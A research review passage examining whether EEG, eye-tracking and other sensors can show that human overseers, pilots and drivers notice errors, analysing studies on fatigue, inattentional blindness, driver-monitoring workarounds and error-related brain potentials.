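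Hamann and Carstengerdes ran two experiments to separate workload from fatigue, using EEG and fNIRS together. In one, 35 people did a memory task at four levels of difficulty in a flight simulator for only about 45 minutes, to keep fatigue low. In the other, people did the same task at one moderate level for 90 minutes. Their self-rated fatigue rose about twice as much as in the shorter experiment, while their self-rated workload stayed steady.

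The two sensors together could distinguish all four levels of difficulty, which neither could do alone. But frontal theta also rose with fatigue, and alpha did not change reliably with workload. The fNIRS results were inconclusive about whether that sensor can distinguish workload from fatigue. Hamann and Carstengerdes conclude that, even in a laboratory, activity at the front of the brain shows that demand is rising but not why.

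They now recommend adding heart data, gaze data and information about the flight. If frontal activity and heart rate rise as the aircraft reports a system failure, the pilot is probably under a heavy workload. If frontal activity rises after hours of uneventful flight, the pilot is probably tired. In this example, telling workload from fatigue depends largely on the information about the flight. Researchers still have to find out how much weight to give each source, and whether the same weights suit different pilots and situations.

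Adding a sensor can also appear to improve accuracy more than it does. Harrivel, Liles and colleagues (2016), in *Psychophysiological Sensing and State Classification for Attention Management in Commercial Aviation*, trained programs to recognise pilots' states of attention. For one pilot, accuracy rose from 86% with EEG alone to 90% with EEG and skin conductance, which increases with sweating, but the EEG-only test had four states to tell apart and the combined test had three. On those three states, EEG alone was right 89% of the time. Both versions had trouble with diverted attention, in which a second task keeps interrupting the first. This is one of the states that matter most for an overseer with other work to do. The programs recognised one form of it 17% of the time with EEG alone and 41% with both sensors.

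*The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), a review of head-worn sensors and eye tracking, reports that no workable system for monitoring pilots' mental states is in use. EEG and fNIRS require a tight cap or headband, and electrical equipment and speech interfere with EEG. Most studies analyse the data afterwards and report group averages, but a cockpit system would have to assess one pilot in real time. It would probably need calibrating for each pilot, perhaps repeatedly.

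### A truck on the runway

*Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) tested whether pupil size is related to noticing something unexpected. Sixty people who were not airline pilots either landed a simulated aircraft or watched it fly the approach by itself. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The simulation stopped just before the aircraft landed, and participants filled in a questionnaire about what they had seen. Twenty-four gave no sign of having seen the truck.

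| | Full automation | Automatic speed, manual steering | Fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload rating (out of 100) | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Missed the truck | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

People with the least to do missed the truck most often, but those with the most to do did not do best. This fits a common belief in aviation that a medium workload is ideal, though only the difference between full and partial automation was statistically significant.

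Kennedy had usable pupil data for 50 participants, and those with larger pupils were more likely to have seen the truck. Based on an equation fitted to the data, someone with 3 mm pupils had about a 52% chance of missing it, and someone with 4 mm pupils about 21%. But pupil sizes overlapped considerably between those who saw the truck and those who missed it. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw it would have the larger pupils about 69% of the time (uncertainty range 54% to 85%), compared with 50% by chance.

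Kennedy suggests that eye trackers could use pupil size to identify periods when a pilot is likely to miss something. For that to work, pupil size would have to differ before the truck appeared, but Kennedy measured it during the eight seconds after the truck started moving. Pupils respond to events within about a second, so seeing the truck may have widened some people's pupils. An average over eight seconds can't show whether their pupils were already different or changed because they saw the truck.

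Pupil size may also have partly reflected which group a person was in. People under full automation reported the lowest workload and missed the truck most often, and people who reported a lower workload tended to have smaller pupils. Participants also ranged in age from 20 to 64, and pupils shrink with age.

An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues (2013) found no link between pupil size and noticing an unexpected object on a screen. Kennedy argues that their task was too monotonous and that participants had to keep their eyes fixed on one point. That may be right, but then the link depends on the task, and an overseer's job could resemble either experiment.

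### Alert people miss errors, and tired people catch them

The best evidence that measures of a person's state can indicate a risk that they will miss something comes from long, dull laboratory tasks. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* describes an experiment in which people watched a clock hand and had to notice when it skipped a step. Their alpha activity increased about ten seconds before they missed a skip. In another task, alpha activity increased up to 20 seconds before an error. In a more recent version of the clock experiment, the display also flickered faintly 14 times a second, which produces a matching rhythm in the EEG of someone attending to it. That rhythm weakened before lapses.

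A warning ten seconds ahead could be useful, since someone could take a break or a colleague could take over. But these patterns are averages over many lapses, so a miss may not follow every rise in alpha, and people may still miss things when alpha is low.

Suppose 100 errors reach an overseer, 80 while they are alert and 20 while they are tired. They catch 70% of errors when alert and 40% when tired:

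| | Alert | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 56 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 24 | 12 |

Even a perfect fatigue sensor would show that the overseer was alert during 24 of the 36 misses and tired during eight catches. Fatigue does make this overseer worse, so the sensor is a reasonable guide to when they need a break, but a poor guide to whether they caught a particular error.

Fatigue is only one reason people miss things. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) says that the lapses of attention airline crews describe in NASA's incident reports were "frequently not associated with fatigue". The crews blamed monotony, repetition and familiarity, among other things. Measures of engagement might detect some of these lapses, but they can't detect a lack of knowledge. A programmer can concentrate hard on an incorrect assertion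 and still accept it, as many of Kaufman and Murali's participants probably did. In Kennedy's experiment, four of the 20 people in the best-performing group missed a truck on the runway in front of them.

### Monitoring drivers in partly automated cars

Cars are the main everyday example of monitoring human overseers. Partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road and take over when necessary. The EU began requiring basic distraction monitoring in new types of vehicle in July 2024 and extended the requirement to all new vehicles in July 2026, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*.

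Partially automated cars typically monitor the driver's behaviour, not heart rate or brain activity. They check for hands on the steering wheel or use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car warns them.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how people adapt to these warnings. The researchers lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. Tesla's Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver didn't, it displayed a silent alert, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

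Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts. Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, but alerts that ended at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331. The drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to stop an alert before it escalated. By the fourth week, they also spent more of the time around silent alerts with both hands off the wheel, looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving.

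The alerts did change drivers' immediate behavior. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time before a silent alert and 35% afterwards. But while the alert was showing, they looked at the road only 56% of the time, down from 77%, because they looked at the car's central screen, where the alert appeared. In about half of the silent alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers sometimes stopped an alert by nudging the wheel with a knee.

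Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around alerts and had no comparison group that drove without alerts. Their study therefore can't show whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips, or whether they would have been less attentive without alerts. The lockouts may have discouraged the most persistent misuse. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and only one of the 16 happened in the fourth week.

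IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also reports frequent distraction in a month-long study of 29 people driving Volvos. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with partial automation on than off. The group whose cars had updated attention reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system.

A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool with a nudge of the wheel, but like all gaze measures, it records only where the eyes point. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) examines two US crashes from 2024 in which a Ford using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. In both, neither the driver nor the car braked. In San Antonio, the driver had repeatedly looked away, and investigators found that even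 a brief glance at the road reset the monitor's distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The monitor could not distinguish watching the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so it would have let her use a phone held there without warning her.

Brain measures might not have done better. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, tested people on real highways before and after six to eight weeks of practice with partial automation. After practice, drivers using the automation paid less attention to their surroundings on the simpler highway, but their theta and alpha brain rhythms showed no sign that the automation had reduced their workload or engagement.

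## How the brain responds when a person notices an error

EEG can detect gradual changes in workload and fatigue, but it can also pick up much faster responses. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied a brief change in voltage that occurs within half a second of a mistake. They call it an error-related potential, and it is the closest thing researchers have to a physical sign that a person has noticed an error.

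### Finding the response in the recording

A single error-related potential is hard to see in a raw EEG recording because it is only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and blinks, muscle tension and other brain activity all produce larger signals. Researchers therefore average the recordings from many errors.

A common way to get people to make errors is the flanker task. Participants see a row of five arrows and must quickly press a key for the direction of the middle one. The outer arrows sometimes point the other way, which leads people to press the wrong key. De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, used this task with 19 people, and their analysis follows the usual steps:

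1. The computer marks the exact moment of each key press in the EEG recording. This is time-locking.
2. Software cuts out a segment around each mark, from 0.2 seconds before it to 0.8 seconds after.
3. The researchers remove the traces of blinks and discard segments that are still too noisy.
4. They subtract the average voltage before the mark from each segment, so that all segments start from about zero.
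5. They average the segments that followed errors, do the same for correct responses, and compare the two averages.

Averaging works because activity unrelated to the key press is as likely to be positive as negative at any given moment, so it mostly cancels out. A response that always comes at the same delay does not. The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of segments:

noise in the average = noise in one segment / √(number of segments)

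If the noise in one segment is 10 microvolts, a response of 4 microvolts is hard to distinguish from the noise. Averaging 100 segments reduces the noise to 1 microvolt, which makes the response easy to see.

Two responses appear after a wrong key press. The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp that peaks within 100 milliseconds. The error positivity, or Pe, is a rise that follows at roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds.

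### Which response goes with awareness

A brain response can be used to check whether an overseer notices errors only if it appears when they notice an error and not when they miss one. The error-related negativity (ERN) does not seem to meet this requirement.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues tested this in 2001 with a task in which people had to look away from something that suddenly appeared on a screen. People often make the mistake of glancing at it first, sometimes without realising it. The Pe was larger after mistakes that people noticed, while the ERN was similar either way. A later review by Overbeek and colleagues found the same pattern across studies, according to Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*.

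People can also notice an error without producing an ERN, as Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) report in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*. So the presence or absence of an ERN doesn't prove whether someone noticed an error.

The Pe is a better candidate, but it isn't unique to errors. In *Right but Still Lousy*, Löschner and Steinhauser (2025) found that it also follows correct responses that turn out badly. If the same is true of people watching a machine, an overseer might produce a Pe when reading a correct but unwelcome result. Some researchers also think the Pe reflects a gradual buildup of evidence that something went wrong. If so, there may be no sharp line between catching an error and vaguely suspecting one.

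### Watching a machine make mistakes

De Visser and colleagues tested whether similar responses occur when people watch an algorithm make errors. Participants alternated between doing the flanker task themselves and watching what they believed were four algorithms doing it. They saw an arrow, and about 0.6 seconds later one of two small circles lit up to show the algorithm's answer. Every 8 to 24 trials, they had to say whether the last answer had been right.

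Both responses appeared after the algorithms' errors, but they were later and weaker than the responses to people's own errors.

| | After the person's own errors | After an algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Early negativity: when the researchers measured it | 4–44 ms | 202–242 ms |
| Early negativity: difference from correct responses | −10.1 µV | −2.0 µV |
| Later positivity: when the researchers measured it | 150–210 ms | 286–346 ms |
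| Later positivity: difference from correct responses | 9.2 µV | 4.2 µV |

The delay makes sense because people know which key they are pressing as they press it, but they can judge an algorithm only after seeing the light and comparing it with the arrow.

De Visser and colleagues also varied the algorithms' reliability and how they were described. Participants read that top programmers had written two of the algorithms and poor programmers the other two. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The descriptions did not affect the EEG, but the later positivity was larger after errors by the more reliable algorithms, averaging 6.3 microvolts for the 90% algorithms and 3.6 for the 60% algorithms.

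This need not contradict the complacency experiments, in which people often missed the failures of reliable machines, because the participants here had nothing else to do and the errors were hard to overlook. When errors are rare, the ones people see may well produce a stronger response, but people aren't more likely to see them.

Stites and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre. Participants saw a white S or H, then a simulated machine-learning model's answer in yellow. This time, the early negativity did not appear. The later positivity followed the model's errors, but was about the same size whether the model was right 60% or 90% of the time.

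A third response, a rise over the back of the head at 500 to 700 milliseconds, was larger after errors by the 90% model. Stites and colleagues compare it to the P300, a response to rare events that matter for a person's task. On this reading, it was more a sign of surprise than of recognising an error.

The experiment couldn't separate surprise from noticing an error, because every surprising answer was also wrong. In real oversight, one often occurs without the other. A good AI system sometimes gives a surprising but correct answer, and an overseer who knows that a system is poor may catch another mistake without being surprised.

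### Human errors, machine errors and trust

People's brains may respond differently to an error depending on who they think made it. In *Human or not human?* (Somon and colleagues, 2019), participants monitored what they believed was either a person or an automated system doing a simple arrow task. Errors by both produced an early negative brain response and a later positive one, but the positive response was smaller when participants believed the system had made the error. Responses to both kinds of error were also weaker when the task was harder.

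*When Actions Go Awry* (Pfister, Weller and Kunde, 2020) similarly found that an unexpected error by a human partner led to more sustained monitoring than a machine malfunction, although participants saw or heard the same event in both cases. *To err is human* (Neszmélyi and Pfister, 2025) also reports that EEG responses differ between interactions with people and with machines.

The difference doesn't always go in the same direction. In an exploratory experiment on physical coordination, people had stronger responses with a robot partner than with a human one. A program trained on responses to human errors could therefore set its threshold too high or too low for machine errors.

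The results on trust also conflict. De Visser and colleagues found that the later positivity tended to be larger when people said they trusted the algorithm more. But participants put more trust in the algorithms that were 90% reliable, which also made errors less often. The trust analysis did not control for reliability, so the link could be explained by how rare the errors were.

Stites and colleagues found no such link for the later positivity. For the third response, they found a correlation in one of four conditions, where people with larger responses trusted the model *less*. Telling participants in advance which letter the model handled badly changed neither their brain responses nor their trust ratings. If trust does alter these responses, nobody has yet shown how in a way that lets an analyst correct for it.

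### A slightly more realistic task

*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, by Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), describes a task closer to real oversight. Eighteen people watched a simulated aircraft fly towards an obstacle. The system announced whether it would turn left or right, and participants judged whether other obstacles made that the wrong choice. The system was wrong 40% of the time, so that there would be enough errors to average the brain responses to them.

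The usual pattern largely disappeared. In the main analysis, the averaged responses to errors and correct choices differed only between about 530 and 610 milliseconds, when the voltage was lower after errors, the reverse of the usual positivity. A follow-up test at the expected time found an early negativity, but it was only 0.7 microvolts larger after errors than after correct choices.

The theta rhythm was a clearer sign. It was stronger after errors than after correct choices from about 160 to 450 milliseconds. Theta is practical to use because the waves don't have to line up exactly from one event to the next, but it also rises with workload and fatigue.

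The theta response to errors weakened from the start of a session to the end, while participants' accuracy stayed the same. Somon and colleagues suggest that participants may have been monitoring less or may have got used to the task. Either way, an estimate of how many errors participants caught, based on theta, would have wrongly shown them getting worse.

Participants judged 97.6% of the system's choices correctly, and the researchers left the misjudged ones out of the EEG analysis. In Stites and colleagues' experiment, participants answered 93% to 97% of the check questions correctly. Such high accuracy helps researchers measure the response to a noticed error, but it leaves almost no missed errors to compare it with. The experiments therefore show that the EEG differs between a machine's errors and its correct answers, but not that it differs between the machine errors people caught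 and the ones they missed. A check on an overseer would need that second difference, and for evidence of it researchers have to rely on studies of people's own slips or of missed alarms.

### Alarms that pilots don't hear

Pilots sometimes fail to hear a clearly audible alarm, usually when they are very busy. Researchers call this inattentional deafness, by analogy with inattentional blindness. Because the same sound occurs at a known moment whether or not the pilot notices it, researchers can compare the brain's responses to noticed and missed alarms.

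Dehais and colleagues found that the brain responded less to missed alarms than to heard ones. The responses differed mainly at an early stage, related to perceiving the sound, and a later stage, related to paying attention to it. According to Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) in *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, they could also tell whether an alarm had been missed or heard from the response to that alarm alone, without averaging over several.

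Of the EEG findings here, this is the most encouraging for checking overseers, but it depends on an audible alarm, which a silent defect doesn't produce. A pilot can also hear an alarm and misunderstand it, as the Helios crew seem to have done. In that case, a normal brain response to the sound would be misleading.

Klaproth and colleagues tried to use the same idea to follow what pilots had taken in during a flight. Twenty-four aircrew, mostly military pilots, first listened to a series of tones and counted those of a particular pitch. The researchers trained a program for each person to distinguish the EEG response to these relevant tones from the response to irrelevant ones. Then the pilots flew a business jet simulator alone. They received instructions from air traffic control and a series of alerts, the last of which was for an engine fire. For each event, the program used less than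 a second of EEG to estimate whether the pilot had treated the sound as relevant or irrelevant.

The researchers fed these judgments into a computer model that predicted each pilot's behaviour. The basic version, which assumed that pilots would respond correctly to every message within 25 seconds, was right 72% of the time. With the EEG data, accuracy rose to 87%.

That increase is weaker evidence than it appears. The basic model failed to explain 58 of the 210 events from 21 pilots. In those 58, the pilot did the wrong thing or nothing. The second model counted such an event as explained if the EEG program had labelled the sound "irrelevant" to the pilot. Because the label could not count against the model when a pilot responded correctly, adding EEG could raise the score but never lower it. The EEG labels explained 30 of the 58 events. Coin tosses would have explained about 29, giving an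 overall accuracy of about 86%.

The EEG program may still have detected a real signal. Testing this would require checking whether it output "irrelevant" more often when pilots failed to respond than when they responded properly.

### From averages to single errors

An auditor also can't tell from an average which errors an overseer caught. The average response could be weaker because the overseer noticed only half of the errors, or because they noticed all of them but responded less strongly to each.

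Collecting enough errors is another problem. De Visser and colleagues had about 43 usable errors per participant from each of the 90% algorithms. An overseer whose system erred once in 1,000 outputs would have to review about 43,000 outputs to see that many.

Programs can instead classify single responses by learning from many examples what a person's EEG looks like after each kind of event. Klaproth and colleagues put the typical accuracy at 65% to 95%. Their program averaged 86% on the tones, and the threshold for doing better than chance was 78%. It fell short of that threshold for three of the 24 participants, partly because of technical problems with the recordings.

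Other researchers have used single responses to correct a robot. A person watches the robot arm reach for one of two targets. If the EEG contains an error response, the arm switches to the other target mid-reach, without anyone pressing a button. It helps that there are only two targets and that the person can see at once which is right.

Telling whose error it was seems harder. In one experiment, 11 people followed a path on a screen together with a software agent, and either could cause a deviation. The response was stronger when people had caused the deviation themselves. A program that used features chosen for each person distinguished their own errors from the agent's with 72.64% accuracy. Overseers also make slips at the computer, such as typing errors, and a program could mistake the response to a slip for a sign that the overseer had caught the AI's error.

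Recordings made in a moving aircraft contain more interference than these laboratory ones, so accuracy there could be lower.

### When there is no moment to look at

All these methods depend on knowing when the error became visible. In the flanker experiments, this happened when the light came on or the yellow letter appeared. Somon and colleagues froze their simulation at that point so that everyone had the same information and hand movements wouldn't disturb the recording. Klaproth and colleagues point out that even slight errors in timing affect the analysis.

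Some AI outputs fit this pattern. When software labels a scan "clear" or "bleeding", the label appears at a known moment, and a radiologist who has already studied the images may recognise a wrong label at once. In a long report or a large code change, however, the reader may not notice an error until they reach a table that contradicts it or think about it again later.

Uncertainty of even one second about when a person noticed an error makes the averaged brain response much smaller. Suppose noticing an error produces a response of 4 microvolts that lasts a tenth of a second. If the moment of noticing varies evenly over one second, only about a tenth of the segments will contain the response at any given point, and the average will be 0.4 microvolts. Because noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of segments, researchers would need 100 times as many errors to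 see the response as clearly as if they knew the exact moment of noticing.

A program that classifies single brain responses could search the whole recording. But three minutes of reading contain 360 half-second stretches. If the program wrongly detects an error response in 5% of them, it will produce 18 false detections, which would make one real detection hard to pick out.

An eye tracker could narrow down when a reader noticed an error by recording when they first looked at the flawed passage. That would help with errors that are obvious on sight, such as a wrong date. It would help less with errors that a reader recognises only by comparing several passages, and it can't show when a reader notices that something is missing from a report.

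Asking overseers to press a button when they notice an error would record the time, but the press would already show that they noticed, so the EEG would add little. Errors that people missed, or noticed but did not report, would still have no marker.

Stites and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms may be better than brief brain responses for studying longer deliberation. They would use the rhythms to measure how much effort or attention people put into judging an AI's answer, which is not the same as measuring whether people find the flaw in it.

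### When there is no agreed answer

Competent people disagree about whether many AI outputs contain an error, whereas everyone can see which way an arrow points. Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, studied EEG activity when people can't tell who is right.

Thirty-four people judged whether each of 560 faces was a photograph of a real person or an AI-generated image. An AI's verdict appeared 300 milliseconds after their own. The researchers had programmed the AI to contradict the participant on 25% of faces, regardless of whether the participant was right, but told participants that it judged each face independently and might be wrong.

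When the AI disagreed with participants, their EEG showed a sequence similar to the one that follows a machine's error: a negative response at about 300 milliseconds, then positive ones until about 750. But participants were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Because the AI's contradictions were unrelated to the truth, it must also have been right in about half of these disagreements. The response therefore indicated disagreement, whether the AI or the participant was wrong.

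An overseer who wrongly rejects a sound output could therefore produce the same response as one who catches an error. If the overseer shares the AI's mistake, there is no disagreement to respond to, as would be the case for the programmers who accepted incorrect assertions with full confidence. An auditor who plants the errors knows which outputs are wrong and can tell these cases apart.

The response also depended on what participants had just judged the face to be. After a "real" judgment, a disagreement produced a clear positive response of 2.4 microvolts at about 480 milliseconds. After a "fake" judgment, that response was close to zero, and the earlier negative response was stronger. A program that detected only the later response would have missed many of the disagreements that followed a "fake" judgment.

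Roeder and colleagues also found that brain activity before the AI's verdict appeared, while participants were still looking at the face, correlated with changes in how reliable they thought the AI was. They suggest that participants judged the AI partly by how sure they were of their own answers. The article is a preprint, and the journal eLife's published assessment calls the study useful but its experimental design incomplete, in part because the structure of the task and the role of the AI's feedback are unclear. Participants also gave their own answer first, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did, so the brain response might be weaker in people who start by reading what the AI wrote.

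## Detecting pilots' own errors from sensors in flight

Vibration, electrical interference and tight turns could make EEG less reliable in an aircraft than in a laboratory. McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, tested whether sensors could detect pilots' own errors under these conditions. A program using EEG was right almost 88% of the time in the air. But nobody in the experiment was watching a machine for mistakes.

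### Nine pilots and a tablet

The participants were nine male commercial pilots from the defence company BAE Systems' network. During the test, each sat in a small Diamond DA42 aircraft and worked on a tablet attached to the cockpit window with a suction cup. Another pilot flew, and a third person looked after the equipment.

The tablet presented several tasks at once. Participants had to track convoy positions from audio updates, classify ground targets before they moved off the screen, and acknowledge warnings within five seconds. Software logged the time of every error: a wrong convoy position, a misclassified or unclassified target, or an unanswered warning. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, each lasting three minutes. At the harder levels, events were more frequent and participants had less time to respond.

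All nine pilots did the tasks first in a laboratory, then in straight and level flight, and finally in spiral descents at 2G, twice the normal force of gravity. Each wore a 24-electrode EEG cap. Only four provided eye-tracking data, because the others needed prescription glasses to fly.

McGuire and Moshfeghi cut the recordings into one-second windows. Half of the windows they used came from times of logged errors and half from times without one, so guessing which kind a window was would be right 50% of the time. They reduced each window to a set of features, such as the strength of different brain rhythms or the number of eye movements. They then trained three standard types of classifier to tell the two kinds of window apart: a random forest and AdaBoost, which both combine many simple decision rules, and a basic neural network.

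| | Laboratory | In flight | In flight, tested on a pilot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (nine pilots) | 89.23% | 87.83% | 86.80% |
| Eye tracking (four pilots) | 83.27% | 82.50% | 81.57% |

EEG accuracy averaged 2.1 percentage points lower in the 2G spirals than in level flight. Heart signals were almost useless, with an accuracy of about 52%. McGuire and Moshfeghi suspect that the physical demands of flight masked any effect of errors on the heart. A separate laboratory result would have tested that explanation, but they give only one combined figure for the laboratory and the flights. Windows of five to ten seconds did no better than the one-second window, which contains only one or two heartbeats.

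### What counted as an error

The software logged errors whether or not the pilot noticed them. A pilot who taps the wrong label may realise it at once, and the brain may then produce an error-related potential, but a pilot who never saw a warning won't know they missed it when the five seconds run out. The training data put both cases in the same class, and McGuire and Moshfeghi don't report results for each type of error, so it is unclear whether the program did better on the errors that pilots noticed.

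The tasks also differed from overseeing automation. Pilots judged the convoys and targets themselves, so they had no machine judgment to check. The warnings come closest to monitoring, but they are signals designed to attract attention, not machine errors. The 87.83% is a program's accuracy at detecting that a pilot had just made an error. It doesn't measure whether pilots notice a machine's errors, or whether a sensor can tell that they have.

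A program that detects people's own errors might still be useful for checking overseers, because accepting flawed work is itself an error. Ideally, the program would raise a flag only when an overseer missed the AI's error. But an overseer who believes the flawed work is sound may produce no error response to detect. The unanswered warnings are the nearest equivalent in this study, so separate results for them would have been valuable.

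The tablet had also recorded every error without help from a sensor. *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* (Brouwer, Zander and colleagues, 2015) advises researchers to explain what a body sensor adds to cheaper sources of information. A sensor could add something in a cockpit when no computer has the right answer, for example when a pilot mishears an altitude and enters the wrong one. The program might not recognise that error, though, because it is a different kind from those on the tablet.

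### What else differed between the windows

A classifier can use any difference between its two sets of examples, including differences the researchers didn't mean to measure. Brouwer and colleagues list body movements, events on the screen and the passing of time as common sources of such differences.

A pilot who misclassifies a target has just responded on the tablet, while one who lets a warning expire has not. How much this helped the program depends on what pilots were doing in the windows without errors. McGuire and Moshfeghi say they sampled these from "non-error events", which could mean correct responses or any moment without an error. Correct responses involve much the same hand movements as wrong ones. But if many of the windows came from moments when nothing was happening, the program could have scored well by detecting that the pilot was busy.

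Part of the EEG program's success may also have come from the pilots' eyes rather than their brains. The eye tracker alone gave an accuracy of 82.50%, so the four pilots' eyes evidently behaved differently around errors. McGuire and Moshfeghi filtered the EEG and adjusted its reference level, but they describe no separate step for removing traces of blinks and eye movements. The program also used EEG frequencies of up to 50 cycles a second, and Brouwer and colleagues warn that differences at high frequencies can come from muscles, for instance when people frown.

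Differences in difficulty could also have raised the accuracy. Errors probably cluster in the hardest periods, but McGuire and Moshfeghi spread the error-free windows evenly over all conditions. Suppose that 60% of the errors and a third of the error-free windows came from the hardest level. A program that could recognise only that level, and flagged every window in it, would catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 33% of the other windows. Its accuracy would be 63%, well short of 88% but better than guessing, without detecting anything about the errors themselves.

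Researchers can test whether movement explains an EEG result. In *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, Spüler and Niethammer (2015) had ten people use a thumbstick to steer a cursor around falling blocks in a video game. A program could tell the EEG after a collision from error-free EEG about 75% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when they trained the program on eye signals alone, and to 56% when they trained it on thumbstick position alone, so movement explained little of their EEG result. McGuire and Moshfeghi report no similar test using the pilots' taps and the events on the tablet.

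Their program may well have detected a brain response to errors, but it's unclear from the study how much of its accuracy came from that. Brouwer and colleagues point out that a confounding factor can still be useful in practice if it reliably accompanies what researchers want to detect. However, a program that relied on such a factor would probably fail on a different task, and a camera or a log of key presses might detect the same factor more cheaply.

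### Testing on new pilots

The last column of the table comes from a stricter test. The researchers trained the program on eight pilots, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each pilot had been left out once. Accuracy in flight was still 86.80%.

This test guards against a common way of overestimating accuracy. EEG recordings drift over a session as electrodes shift and people relax or get tired, so windows recorded close together tend to look alike whatever the person was doing. If one of these windows is in the training data and another is in the test data, a program can classify the second correctly just because it resembles the first.

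Shuffling windows of data before dividing them into training and test sets can greatly inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, analysed EEG from 74 people doing easy and hard versions of a memory task. One type of classifier told the versions apart 69.8% of the time on a block of data left out of training, but 85.2% of the time when the researchers shuffled the windows first. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, scrambled the labels on half of the blocks, and accuracy on shuffled windows did not fall. Their classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the blocks rather than the mental states.

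McGuire and Moshfeghi's accuracies for individual pilots could be inflated in this way, because each came from dividing up one pilot's recordings. They ranged from 72% to 92%, and seven of the nine were above 85%. Any inflation may be smaller than in the memory experiments, because errors and error-free moments alternated throughout the session, whereas each condition in the memory experiments filled a long block. Testing on a pilot whose recordings were all left out of training avoids the problem.

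Testing the program on a new pilot doesn't remove factors that all the pilots had in common, such as the layout of the tablet or the way a warning expired. Accuracy fell by only about one point in this test, which is surprising because Schroeder and colleagues describe generalising from one person to another as a major challenge in this field. Pilots' brains may respond to errors in very similar ways, or the program may have been detecting something about the task. The two tests may also have been more alike than their names suggest. McGuire and Moshfeghi call the first one "within-subject", but they write that they kept pilots separate when dividing the data.

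Nine pilots are too few to show how well the program would work for pilots in general, especially when its accuracy varied by 20 points among them. Safety rules also required everyone to do the 2G spirals last, which makes the small drop in accuracy there hard to interpret. By then the pilots had practised the tasks more and were probably more tired, and either could have changed their EEG. The fixed order matters less for the overall result because each stage included windows both with and without errors.

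### Predicting errors ten seconds ahead

In a follow-up paper, *Towards pre-emptive physiological error classification within airborne environments*, McGuire, Greene and Moshfeghi (2026) report using EEG to predict errors up to ten seconds in advance, with a peak F1 score of 88.7% in the laboratory and 82.0% in flight. The number of pilots, the flight conditions and the tasks match the first study, so this may be a new analysis of the same flights rather than an independent test.

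F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of errors flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the first study's test on new pilots in flight, EEG had a precision of 86.8% and a recall of 83.3%. This gives an F1 of 85.0%, a score that is high only if both figures are. If half of the windows contain errors, a program that flags every window has an F1 of 67%, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The follow-up's 82.0% should be compared with that 67% if that study also used equal numbers of windows with and without errors. The 82.0% is also the best of several results, so typical performance was lower.

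In the laboratory, predicting errors in advance gave a peak F1 of 88.7%, compared with 88.0% for detecting them as they happened in the first study. An error-related potential follows an error, so it can't help a program predict one. If the first program had mainly detected these brief responses, using windows from before the error should have given much worse results. The scores were similar, which suggests that both programs relied largely on something longer-lasting.

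The sensors could be detecting a mental state that precedes errors. In the clock-watching experiment, people's alpha activity rose about ten seconds before a lapse. The sensors could also be detecting the task itself, since a warning that expires has already been on the screen for five seconds, and a pilot about to make an error may already be busy with several targets.

A prediction could be useful in either case, because it might give a crew time to slow down or share out the work. But it can't be evidence that someone noticed an error, because the error hasn't happened yet.

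McGuire and colleagues call their study the first to show that such signals can predict pilots' errors up to ten seconds ahead in operational flight. Dehais, Rida and colleagues (2019) had already tried to predict pilots' errors over a shorter interval in *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens in Real Flight*. Ten volunteers flew a demanding route in a real aircraft and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm. They missed 36% of the alarms. Using the three seconds of EEG before each alarm, the best program predicted with 66.9% accuracy whether the volunteer would miss it.

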